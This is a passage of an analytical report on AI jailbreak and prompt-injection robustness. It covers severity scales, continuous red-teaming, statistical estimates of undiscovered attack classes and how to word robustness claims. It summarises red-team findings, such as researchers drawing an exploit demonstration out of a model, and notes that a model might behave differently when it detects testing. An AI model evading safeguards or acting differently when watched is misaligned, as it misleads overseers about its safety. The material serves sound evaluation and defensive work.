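One episode isn't enough to tell how often a new model will have a weakness like this, or whether longer testing would have found Amazon's technique. The bounties paid people to complete offensive tasks, so a participant who got the model to point out a few simple vulnerabilities would probably have earned nothing and moved on. More hours of the same bounty might not have helped. However, ALICE had found before launch that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, which was a hint of the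 weakness, since Anthropic later described Amazon's finding as a borderline case.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5's return, it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

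| Score | What it measures | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | Output that matches or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
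| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

Assessors add up the scores to find the level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak as informational, however broad or easy it is. They can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

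Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and so be rated informational. But Anthropic also lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and Amazon's researchers obtained a demonstration of an exploit. The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the safeguards worked.

The rating also depends on when it is made. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner detects Log4Shell now, so the same jailbreak would be rated informational. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also means a developer's ratings can improve because other companies' models have caught up,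 without any change in its own safeguards.

CNAS had proposed its own test on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Like Anthropic's scale, it covers how broad a jailbreak is, how dangerous the content is and how many people could obtain the method. It adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although UK AISI's results before launch differed by it. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In June, most of the public evidence about severity came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

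### The wording for Fable 5.1

By September Anthropic was using the scale in its robustness claims. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and that this was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. It explained that a critical jailbreak would be universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, and would affect a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help.

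This is a weaker claim than the one Anthropic made in June. If a team of experts worked for months, found a universal jailbreak and told only the developer, the finding would refute "no universal jailbreak". But it would score zero for discoverability, so it might not count as critical. Expert teams that report privately, such as UK AISI's, are especially likely to produce such findings.

The new wording doesn't imply that anybody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs tested the model for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and found none. 10a Labs, another security company, ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use. In Anthropic's internal test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. But the system card's section on testing these safeguards includes no results from UK AISI, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of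 Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. In four of them, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but Anthropic attributed the critical steps to a second, less capable model the testers had used.

The policy had changed since June. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic also permits inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability but are not working exploits. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore probably not have counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in September.

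## Findings over time and the case for continuous red-teaming

Fable's safeguards and the rules on what it may do both changed between June and September 2026, so a test from early June is a poor guide to what customers were using by autumn. The case for continuous red-teaming starts from changes like these:

- Nobody can list all the possible attacks in advance.
- Attackers and their tools improve.
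- Models, safeguards and products change.
- An old test result is therefore weaker evidence about the system in use now.
- So a developer who makes a robustness claim about the present system has to keep searching for new attacks.

Each step is mostly right. The exceptions matter, though, because they affect how much searching a developer needs and what the search can establish.

### Whether anyone can list the attacks

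Microsoft's AI red team argues from experience that no list of harms can be complete. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that safety benchmarks measure known harms, so they can't cover harms that come with new abilities. When language models became more persuasive, for example, the team built a prototype that could attempt voice scams with no human involved. The paper also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. That result implies that attacks exist, but not that anyone can find them with reasonable effort.

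A developer doesn't always need a list of possible attacks. If an agent's design limits what it can do after an attacker has fooled it, as CaMeL's does, many attacks become harmless even if nobody anticipated them. CSET suggests something similar for red-teaming exercises, in which testers would work from a short list of what the model may do instead of a long list of what it may not. This suits an assistant that can only read a calendar and propose meeting times. It's not much help with a general-purpose chatbot, whose permitted uses are nearly as hard to list as the attacks.

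Attacks that nobody has listed may also fall into a small number of classes. In that case, a developer could find most of the classes and then search less. A record of past findings can help show whether undiscovered classes are running out.

### Better attackers and changing systems

Some of the clearest evidence that search tools improve comes from ordinary software. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The tools were bad at exposing this kind of fault, so even five million runs were very weak evidence that the line was safe.

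Better tools help defenders too. According to Anthropic, after it gave partners access to Mythos Preview, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The likelier explanation is a better search, though a customer who looked only at the number of patches might have concluded that the software had suddenly got worse.

Changes to a product can invalidate earlier results, as when Anthropic's classifiers began passing requests to an older and weaker model. Failing to update a product's components can do the same. Microsoft's red team tested a video-processing application that had new AI features but used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, with a flaw that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The team found the flaw by examining the whole application, and jailbreaking the model would not have revealed it.

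A new model, a new tool for an agent or a newly published attack technique is a better reason to test again than a fixed schedule, and developers don't need to test every day. A system that never changes needs fewer tests, but it still needs some because attackers improve.

### What an old result is still worth

An old red-teaming result loses value gradually, at a rate that depends on how much the current version has in common with the one tested. In Kaur's illustrative example, each failed campaign by a red team divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine, so three independent failed campaigns against the same system divide them by 729. If the developer replaced the model between campaigns, only the last campaign counts in full as evidence about the current system. The earlier two count to the extent that the old models shared the new one's weaknesses, which nobody knows without testing.

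A continuous programme is still a finite series of tests, so Kaur's limits on null results apply to a year of clean weekly tests too. Kaur also points out that if a model recognises when it is being tested and follows a single strategy whenever it does, all the tests together can't provide more evidence than that one strategy reveals. A hundred clean results might then provide little more evidence than one.

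The objection shows that continuous red-teaming can't certify safety. The more modest case for it still holds, because its latest results cover a recent version and recent attackers, and a series of results can be used to measure rates and trends, which a single test can't. The argument for continuing applies only to claims about the present, since a claim such as "this version withstood these attacks in September" stays true without further testing.

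### What a log of findings can measure

A useful log records, for each finding, the date, system version, attack class, severity, effort spent finding it, date of the fix and result of every later retest. A developer can use the log to calculate how many new attack classes turn up per unit of effort, how serious they are, how long fixes take and how often old problems return after an update.

Effort is easy to leave out, and without it the number of findings is nearly meaningless. Suppose that a developer's log looks like this:

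| Quarter | Expert hours | New attack classes | New classes per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 800 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 3 | 1.5 |

Discoveries of new attacks fell by 70% over the year entirely because red-teaming hours were cut, yet the developer could truthfully announce the fall. The apparent rise in the discovery rate in the last quarter also means little, since three discoveries in 200 hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100 hours.

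Something like this may happen in real projects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied vulnerability fixes in several open-source programs. For Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. When fixes fell, we can't tell from their number alone whether fewer people were working and so fixed less, or there was less to fix and so fewer people were needed.

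Adjusting for hours is imperfect, because a gifted attacker achieves more in an hour than a bored one. A developer can partly correct for skill by having each quarter's team also attack an old version that never changes. When successes against the current system fall from 10 to 5, the team has probably become less effective if its successes against the old version also fall, from 20 to 10. If they stay at 20, the current system has probably become harder to break. The old version will eventually stop being a useful baseline, because attackers learn its weaknesses.

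Speed of repair can also mislead because a team that fixes vulnerabilities quickly may still have many of them. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that vulnerabilities in Firefox had shorter lifetimes on average than those in OpenBSD, even though Firefox had nearly ten times as many for its size. Average lifetimes also leave out the vulnerabilities nobody has found yet, which may be the oldest.

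### Whether software gets safer with age

Software developers have been finding and fixing vulnerabilities for decades, so their records can help test whether this leaves fewer to find. The results looked discouraging in 2004, when Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* couldn't rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. If the rate is constant, finding and fixing vulnerabilities barely reduces the number left.

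Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked again with more careful data. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over 7.5 years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They tried seven statistical models of how faults run out. The only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found about two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities by the end of the period.

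However, progress was slow. The original vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and the true figure must be higher because some were still undiscovered. The other 53 vulnerabilities were introduced in later versions. Shi and colleagues extended the record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They reached the similar conclusion that both programs became more secure over time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

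This is decent evidence that persistent searching and fixing makes a system safer, though it has the weakness described above. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill, and they acknowledge that a fair measure would have to adjust for this. The 27-year-old vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, for example, must have been there for most of the period they studied, so the decline in reports reflected what the searchers of the time were able to find.

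OpenBSD is also an optimistic comparison for AI models, because its fixes were more likely to last. At the end of the study, 61% of its lines of code were unchanged from the beginning, so a fix made in the first year would usually still be working in the last. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour everywhere at once, and a weakness that training removed from one version may come back in the next. In Franco's experiments, Fable 5.1 appeared easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. The OpenBSD result probably applies better to safeguards written as ordinary program code, which a developer can keep when the model changes.

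### The chance that the next finding is new

Counting discoveries shows how fast new attack classes have been turning up. Testers can also estimate how likely the next finding is to be new, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, The Fuzzing Book). Ecologists use it to estimate how many of the animals they have yet to catch belong to species they haven't seen. Marcel Böhme applied it in *STADS* (2018) to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In fuzzing, a new "species" might be a part of the code that no earlier input had reached.

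The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a red team has sorted 400 successful attacks into classes, and 12 of the classes contain a single attack, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

This works because the next finding, if it comes from the same process, is in much the same position as one removed at random from the 400. The removed finding would be new to someone who had seen the other 399 only if none of them belonged to its class, which is true of 12 findings out of 400.

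At 3%, the team should expect to see a new class after about 33 more findings, and it has a 78% chance of seeing at least one in the next 50. The estimate is rough, since chance variation in the number of single cases alone would allow anything from about 1.5% to 5%. It also doesn't show how many classes remain. The missing 3% could be one fairly common class or hundreds of very rare ones, and any of them could be more dangerous than everything in the log.

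The estimate depends heavily on how classes are defined. If the team counts every rewording as a separate class, most findings will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If it uses a few broad labels such as "role-play", the estimate will fall to zero. Repeated findings also distort the estimate. If half of the 400 findings were copies of one trick from one person, like the near-identical attacks in Gray Swan's contest, leaving them out would double the estimate to 6%.

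Findings that arrive together cause a different error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose hundredth test enters a rarely visited region and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. They count the tests that contain something unique, instead of the unique things themselves, and get 0.03. This method cut the typical error to a fifth on eight real programs. A red team can do the same by counting an expert's report as one observation, even if it describes five related attacks.

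Fixing the system also changes the calculation. Once a developer has blocked every known class, any further success must come from a new class or a failed fix, so the share of findings that are new will rise towards 100% even as the system improves. For a system under repair, it is better to estimate the chance of finding a new class per attempt. If the 400 findings took 100,000 attempts, the 12 single cases imply about one new class per 8,300 attempts.

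In fuzzing, the method can be useful even when a campaign finds no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because the first error would be something new. Calculating the bound requires a record of which code each input reached. Language models have no agreed equivalent, so a red team with no successes can't make the same calculation from its log.

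### Attackers who learn

All of these estimates assume that the next attack comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and adaptive attackers deliberately violate that assumption. Even fairly simple learning makes the estimates unreliable. Greybox fuzzers, the most widely used kind, keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these tools, because the chance of hitting a particular error grows as the search proceeds. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

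Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that allow for this, but they designed them for fuzzers, whose way of learning is known. Nobody has a comparable model of a person who picks up new techniques during testing. The 3% is therefore best understood as a measure of how close this red team, with these methods, is to running out of ideas. When the figure is low, there is good reason to bring in different attackers instead of stopping.

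### The rising cost of new discoveries

If a search stays the same, the computation needed for each new discovery rises very quickly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed over four years of computing time on nearly 300 open-source programs. They worked out the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timings of real runs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it.

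A search finds the common bugs first. If one bug turns up on one input in a thousand, a second on one in ten thousand and a third on one in a hundred thousand, each takes about ten times as much searching to find as the one before.

This favours whoever searches first. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month. This is perhaps the best argument for a developer to keep searching, because a sustained search supports the claim that an attack would take a lot of resources to find, even though one probably exists.

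A falling discovery rate doesn't prove that the fixes are working. Even if nobody fixed anything, new findings would become rarer under constant effort because the team would already have found the easy ones.

The cost curve also applies to only one method of searching. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD for flaws, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, according to a company statement quoted by PC Gamer. That is at most several hundred dollars per finding in a system that experts had been examining for decades, though many of the findings may have been minor. If new flaws have become very expensive for a developer to find, its system is well protected against attackers who search in the same way, but may be badly exposed to an attacker with a better tool.

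### Fixes that leave the cause in place

Continuous red-teaming includes fixing the problems testers find, and critics object that developers may block the attacks they know about without removing the underlying weakness. This risk is greater with AI than with ordinary software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* observes that traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and explainable, whereas testers often have little idea why a prompt worked or what other prompts would work too. An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code can understand why the correction is enough, but an engineer who trains a model on a successful jailbreak can only check whether that jailbreak still works.

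Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles. Its red team recommends these cycles to make attacks harder, but warns that repairs may also introduce new risks. It therefore suggests that attackers and defenders work together continuously instead of handing over a list of problems once.

Testers need to try more than the original attack to find out whether a fix addressed the underlying cause. Suppose a developer has marked 40 attacks as fixed. Replaying them produces no successes, but a red-teamer who knows about the fixes gets 18 of them working again with modest changes. The recurrence rate is 0% by the first test and 45% by the second, and the second is a much better indication of what a real attacker could do. Testers should also rerun ordinary tasks to see whether the fix blocks legitimate work.

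*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that many published evaluations report how often attacks succeed, with too little attention to whether the attacks are new or how many kinds of harm they cover. Readers then can't easily tell whether a model has improved broadly or only learned a familiar test.

### Money and publicity

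Continuous search seems to favour large companies, because a small firm could never match the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-Red. The size of the gap in human testing is hard to establish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found that companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their expert teams cost.

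Companies' red-teaming results probably differ less than their spending does. If new discoveries follow the pattern that Böhme and Falk found, a company with ten times its rival's budget finds only a few more weaknesses. Inexpensive methods can also be effective, since Microsoft's red team finds that simple attacks often work and that real attackers prefer them. Microsoft has released its automation tool, PyRIT, for anyone to use. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the company's alliance with universities and regional experts as a way to identify emerging risks. A small firm that builds on somebody else's model can leave part of the search for jailbreaks to the model's developer and concentrate on the tools and data it has added itself, which nobody else is likely to test.

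Feffer and colleagues' sharper criticism is that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. Their six cases give this some support. Only three of the exercises led to specific examples of harmful behaviour being published. In some, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which yields many findings but leaves harder areas untested. CSET adds that people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that it will be safe.

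A permanent programme could make this worse, because the people running it can always present their latest discovery as a success, whereas a single test can end in failure. The best evidence that red-teaming is not theatre is that its findings have consequences, such as a delayed release or a changed product. OpenAI's update to the Atlas browser partly meets that standard.

A programme run in good faith may also look for problems in the wrong place. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of what a developer needs. Such a focus would miss problems like the outdated copy of FFmpeg.

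### What fixed sets are for

Results from continuous programmes are hard to compare. The attackers, the effort and the definition of an attack class differ between companies and change over time within each one, so discovery rates are not a sound basis for ranking developers. As partial remedies, CSET proposes including a version of the model without safeguards in each exercise as a control, and measuring how much testers had to alter a prompt to get past the safeguards on different versions of a model.

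A fixed set is much better suited to comparing versions, because every version faces exactly the same attacks. It can also reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose that 20 of 500 attacks succeed against the old version and 20 against the new one. The attack success rate is 4% both times, but if the old version resisted 10 of the attacks that now succeed, the update has reintroduced 10 weaknesses and fixed 10 others. A developer can investigate each of these individually. Since many attacks work only some of the time, testers should run each one repeatedly before deciding that a weakness has returned.

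Fixed sets also take little effort to run because, as Böhme and Falk identified, finding known problems again takes much less effort than finding new ones. A developer can replay thousands of old attacks after every update, including attacks that haven't worked for years, and save its experts for the search for new attacks, which only they can do.

When red-teamers find a new class of attack, the developer fixes the weakness and adds several variants of the attack to the fixed evaluation set, keeping some of them from the people who train the model. Red-teaming also shows how well the set covers new attacks. If red-teamers find 20 new classes in a year and the set already contained something similar to only 5 of them, a perfect score on the set is weak evidence of robustness to the attacks that people are now inventing.

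## How to scope and report a robustness claim

Fixed evaluation sets and continuous red-teaming both produce counts, which someone must then turn into a claim that customers and regulators will rely on. That claim can be carelessly worded even if the test was done well. A supportable claim lets an outside reader work out which system it covers, what finding would refute it, and when it stops applying.

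### The parts of a claim

| Part | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, settings and tools | A new version can be weaker than the old one |
| Safeguards | Off or on, and which version | The model and the product can differ widely |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Resisting a stranger's web page is easier than resisting a user who practises |
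| Attacker | Skill, hours, attempts and money | A weak attacker's failure is weak evidence |
| Trial unit | Attempt, scenario or whole campaign | The unit determines the size of the sample |
| Counts | Successes and trials, as whole numbers | A percentage hides how small a test was |
| Uncertainty | A 95% upper bound for the stated unit | Zero successes doesn't mean a zero rate |
| Positive control | How often the same test broke a vulnerable system | The test may be unable to find failures |
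| Known failures | Attacks that still work | A customer's own use may resemble one of them |
| Dates | When the testing took place | Attackers improve |
| Expiry | Changes that call for a retest or end the claim | The product will change |

The word "safeguards" is too vague by itself. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts at each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with its new ones. A claim about "Opus 4.5 with safeguards" could mean either the 7.6% result, which is barely better than the model alone, or the 1.4% result.

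The denominator also needs a definition. In that test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. This is right for measuring resistance, because an agent that never opens the hostile page has had no attack to resist. A developer who divided by all the planted attacks would get a lower rate for the same model.

Reporting raw counts matters most when a test is small. The 78.6% attack success rate that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell to 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the percentages do come from 14 scenarios, the 95% intervals would be 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them, and the counts would be weak evidence that the safeguards helped at all.

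A list of known failures should be specific. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.5 that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". That is honest and more than many announcements include, but a customer can't learn from such a general warning whether the attacks that worked were aimed at email, shopping or file downloads.

The document that reports a robustness claim also needs a version, because it can change after release. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' published policies, records edits to 251 sentences of that system card two weeks after its release. Many of the edits corrected spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity. Anthropic also added a changelog so that readers can tell whether an edit corrected the punctuation or a result.

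### Kaur's template

Kaur's proposed form for reporting a null result has 22 fields. A developer would complete it once for each model and each category of harm.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Test | Harm category and threat model, procedure (fixed list, adaptive campaign or other), trial unit |
| Counts | Trials, failures, answers per prompt, correlation within clusters, effective sample size |
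| Precision | Exact 95% upper bound, a second bound that allows for clustering, the smallest difference the test aimed to detect, the chance of detecting it |
| Weight | Required likelihood ratio, success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems, evidence per trial, likelihood ratio achieved |
| Reach | Similarity to real use, consistency across rewordings, gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks |
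| Conclusion | Strongest claim the test supports, and whether the failure may be too rare for this kind of test |

Before the test, the developer has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, because otherwise it could pick whatever difference the data happened to support. Kaur wants developers to register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision rules in advance, as drug companies do. In early drug approvals, a small trial without side effects often counted as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine moved to larger trials with plans fixed beforehand.

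The "strongest claim" field can help a developer as well as restrain it. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench. If the worrying failure rate is one in a hundred, the developer may say that the result raises the odds of the safer hypothesis over the worse one at least tenfold. Kaur considers this stronger than any claim in current system cards. If the worrying rate is one in ten thousand, the same result supports only an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate. For some harms, the field should say that no feasible number of clean results could settle the question, and then give the other evidence the developer relies on.

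Current practice is far from this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measured outcome with both the exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another.

The one endpoint is presumably from the model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses separately. The model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. Even this figure, the best documented, is slightly different from the one users care about, which is the rate per answer. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%, and readers can't narrow it further.

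Some reporting has improved since Claude 2. Anthropic's 2026 prompt-injection tables give the exact number of scenarios and how many were broken, but not how many attacks succeeded in each.

Laboratories already hold the counts that the template requires, and publishing them would take almost no effort. Kaur says that laboratories hold all the other required data too, but this is doubtful for several fields, such as the success rate against acceptable systems and the similarity to real attacks. A report that completed only the groups of fields on the test, its counts and its precision would still be far better than most of the documents Kaur reviewed.

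### A claim about Claude Sonnet 5, rewritten

The browser test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much a short claim leaves out. A marketing department might write:

> Claude Sonnet 5 has a 0% attack success rate against prompt injection in the browser.

Anthropic wrote that with its new safeguards, "no successful attacks were observed" against the model. Others who report such results rarely keep wording this careful. The Decoder's story on Opus 5 described the same score as near immunity.

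The weak claim doesn't mention the safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded in 9 of the 129 scenarios. It also gives no date, sample size or description of the attackers. Worst of all, it is in the present tense and has no stated limits, so readers will apply it to attacks that nobody has tried.

The writer has to choose a unit before replacing the zero with an upper bound. Testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, 1,290 in all. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.23%. If the scenario is the unit, the bound is about 2.3%, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. The second bound is better to publish because ten attempts at the same page are not ten independent tests. Anthropic also ran the test without extended thinking and again saw no successful attacks.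 Those runs double the attempts to 2,580 but add no scenarios, so the second bound stays at about 2.3%.

Neither bound covers different kinds of scenarios or stronger attackers. Anthropic selected the 129 scenarios instead of drawing them at random from the web, so even the 2.3% figure applies to a customer only if the scenarios they meet resemble those 129.

The positive control comes from the older Sonnet 4.6. With extended thinking, attacks broke that model in 98 scenarios without safeguards and in 7 with them. The safeguards therefore let something through in about 7% of the scenarios where the model was vulnerable. Suppose they were just as leaky for Sonnet 5, which was vulnerable in only 9 scenarios. The chance of seeing no success would still be about 51%. The zero is therefore no evidence that the safeguards work better on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6, and much of the improvement may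 have come from the model. A supportable version of the claim would be:

> Anthropic's system card of June 30, 2026 reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and the browser safeguards introduced with Mythos 5. Testers ran injection attacks by professional red-teamers ten times in each of 129 scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the scenarios are a fair sample of similar ones, such attacks would succeed within ten attempts in at most 2.3% of them (95% upper bound). With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 9 scenarios. On the older Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded in 98 scenarios without safeguards and 7 with them. The result doesn't cover other kinds of scenario, or attackers who practise on this model and its safeguards. It no longer applies if the model, the safeguards or the browser tools change, or if anyone finds a new kind of attack that works.

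Anthropic could improve on this because it knows details missing from the system card for this test, such as the dates of the runs, the hours the red-teamers spent and the model they practised on. If that model was Opus 4.7, as it was for the September version of the set, the claim should include that.

If there is room for only two sentences, as in an advertisement, these keep the most important limits: "In tests reported in June 2026, none of 1,290 attempted prompt injections across 129 scenarios succeeded against Sonnet 5 with its browser safeguards. Attackers who adapt to the system may do better."

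### Comparing two systems

Customers often want to know which of two systems is more robust, but two well-reported rates aren't enough to tell them. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

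Published jailbreak studies have compared attacks that were allowed different numbers of answers per request. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, a well-known automated attack. Their method collected 392 answers to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, whereas GCG got only one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect the number of answers more than the quality of the attack.

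To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up and no jailbreak. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had used the same requests in a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, and the best method reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a study that counts the best of many attempts should show that its attack beats plain repetition.

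Measuring robustness accurately requires test requests that a model should refuse. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and wouldn't in two. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse robustness score than one that refuses everything.

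The judge can also favour one system. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

measured ASR = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally robust systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a developer should report both kinds of error for each system and each type of attack. In a real case, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful answers.

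These problems are hard to fix later unless the testers kept detailed records, so a developer should save the result of every attempt, even if it publishes only totals. The conditions apply only to comparisons, not to a red team's discovery of a single dangerous failure.

### Reporting a continuous programme

A continuous programme needs a regular report, because a single rate can't describe a system that changes while people attack it. Suppose a company sells an agent that handles email and web research. Its report for one quarter might look like this:

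| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model 3.1 until August 12, then 3.2, with safeguards version 7 throughout |
| Effort | 600 expert hours by eight people, and 40,000 automated attempts |
| Coverage | Email (450 hours) and web pages (150 hours), English only, no work on attached files |
| Findings by severity | 1 critical, 4 high, 15 lower |
| Time to fix | 14 fixed, with a median of 9 days and a maximum of 28 |
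| Unresolved | 6, including 1 high, all open for more than 30 days |
| Retests | Variants of 3 of the 14 fixed attacks worked again |
| Independent testing | An outside team did 120 of the 600 hours, chose its own targets and may publish its results |

Some of these entries would mislead if they appeared alone. The median of 9 days leaves out the six unfixed findings, which are the slowest. If the tenth and eleventh quickest fixes took 14 and 17 days, the median for all 20 findings is about 16 days. The three attacks that worked again also count as unresolved, so only 11 of the 20 findings have a fix that has held so far. The report should put fixes and open failures side by side, because the company could truthfully advertise "14 fixed, typically within 9 days" without mentioning the failures.

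The coverage entry should list what nobody tested. In this example, a reader whose staff receive many attachments learns that the quarter's testing provides no evidence about their main risk. Severity grades need a published scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted after the dispute over Fable 5, and the report should identify who assigned the grades.

A robustness report should give emergency response time separately, because stopping an attack can be much quicker than fixing its cause. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. An outsider with access could check such a claim by timing the response. The 35 seconds don't include the time the company needs to notice the problem, which could be much longer.

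"Independent" can mean many things, so any report that cites outside testers should say who paid them, who chose the targets and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. It should also cover the rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on all four subjects.

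### Retests and expiry

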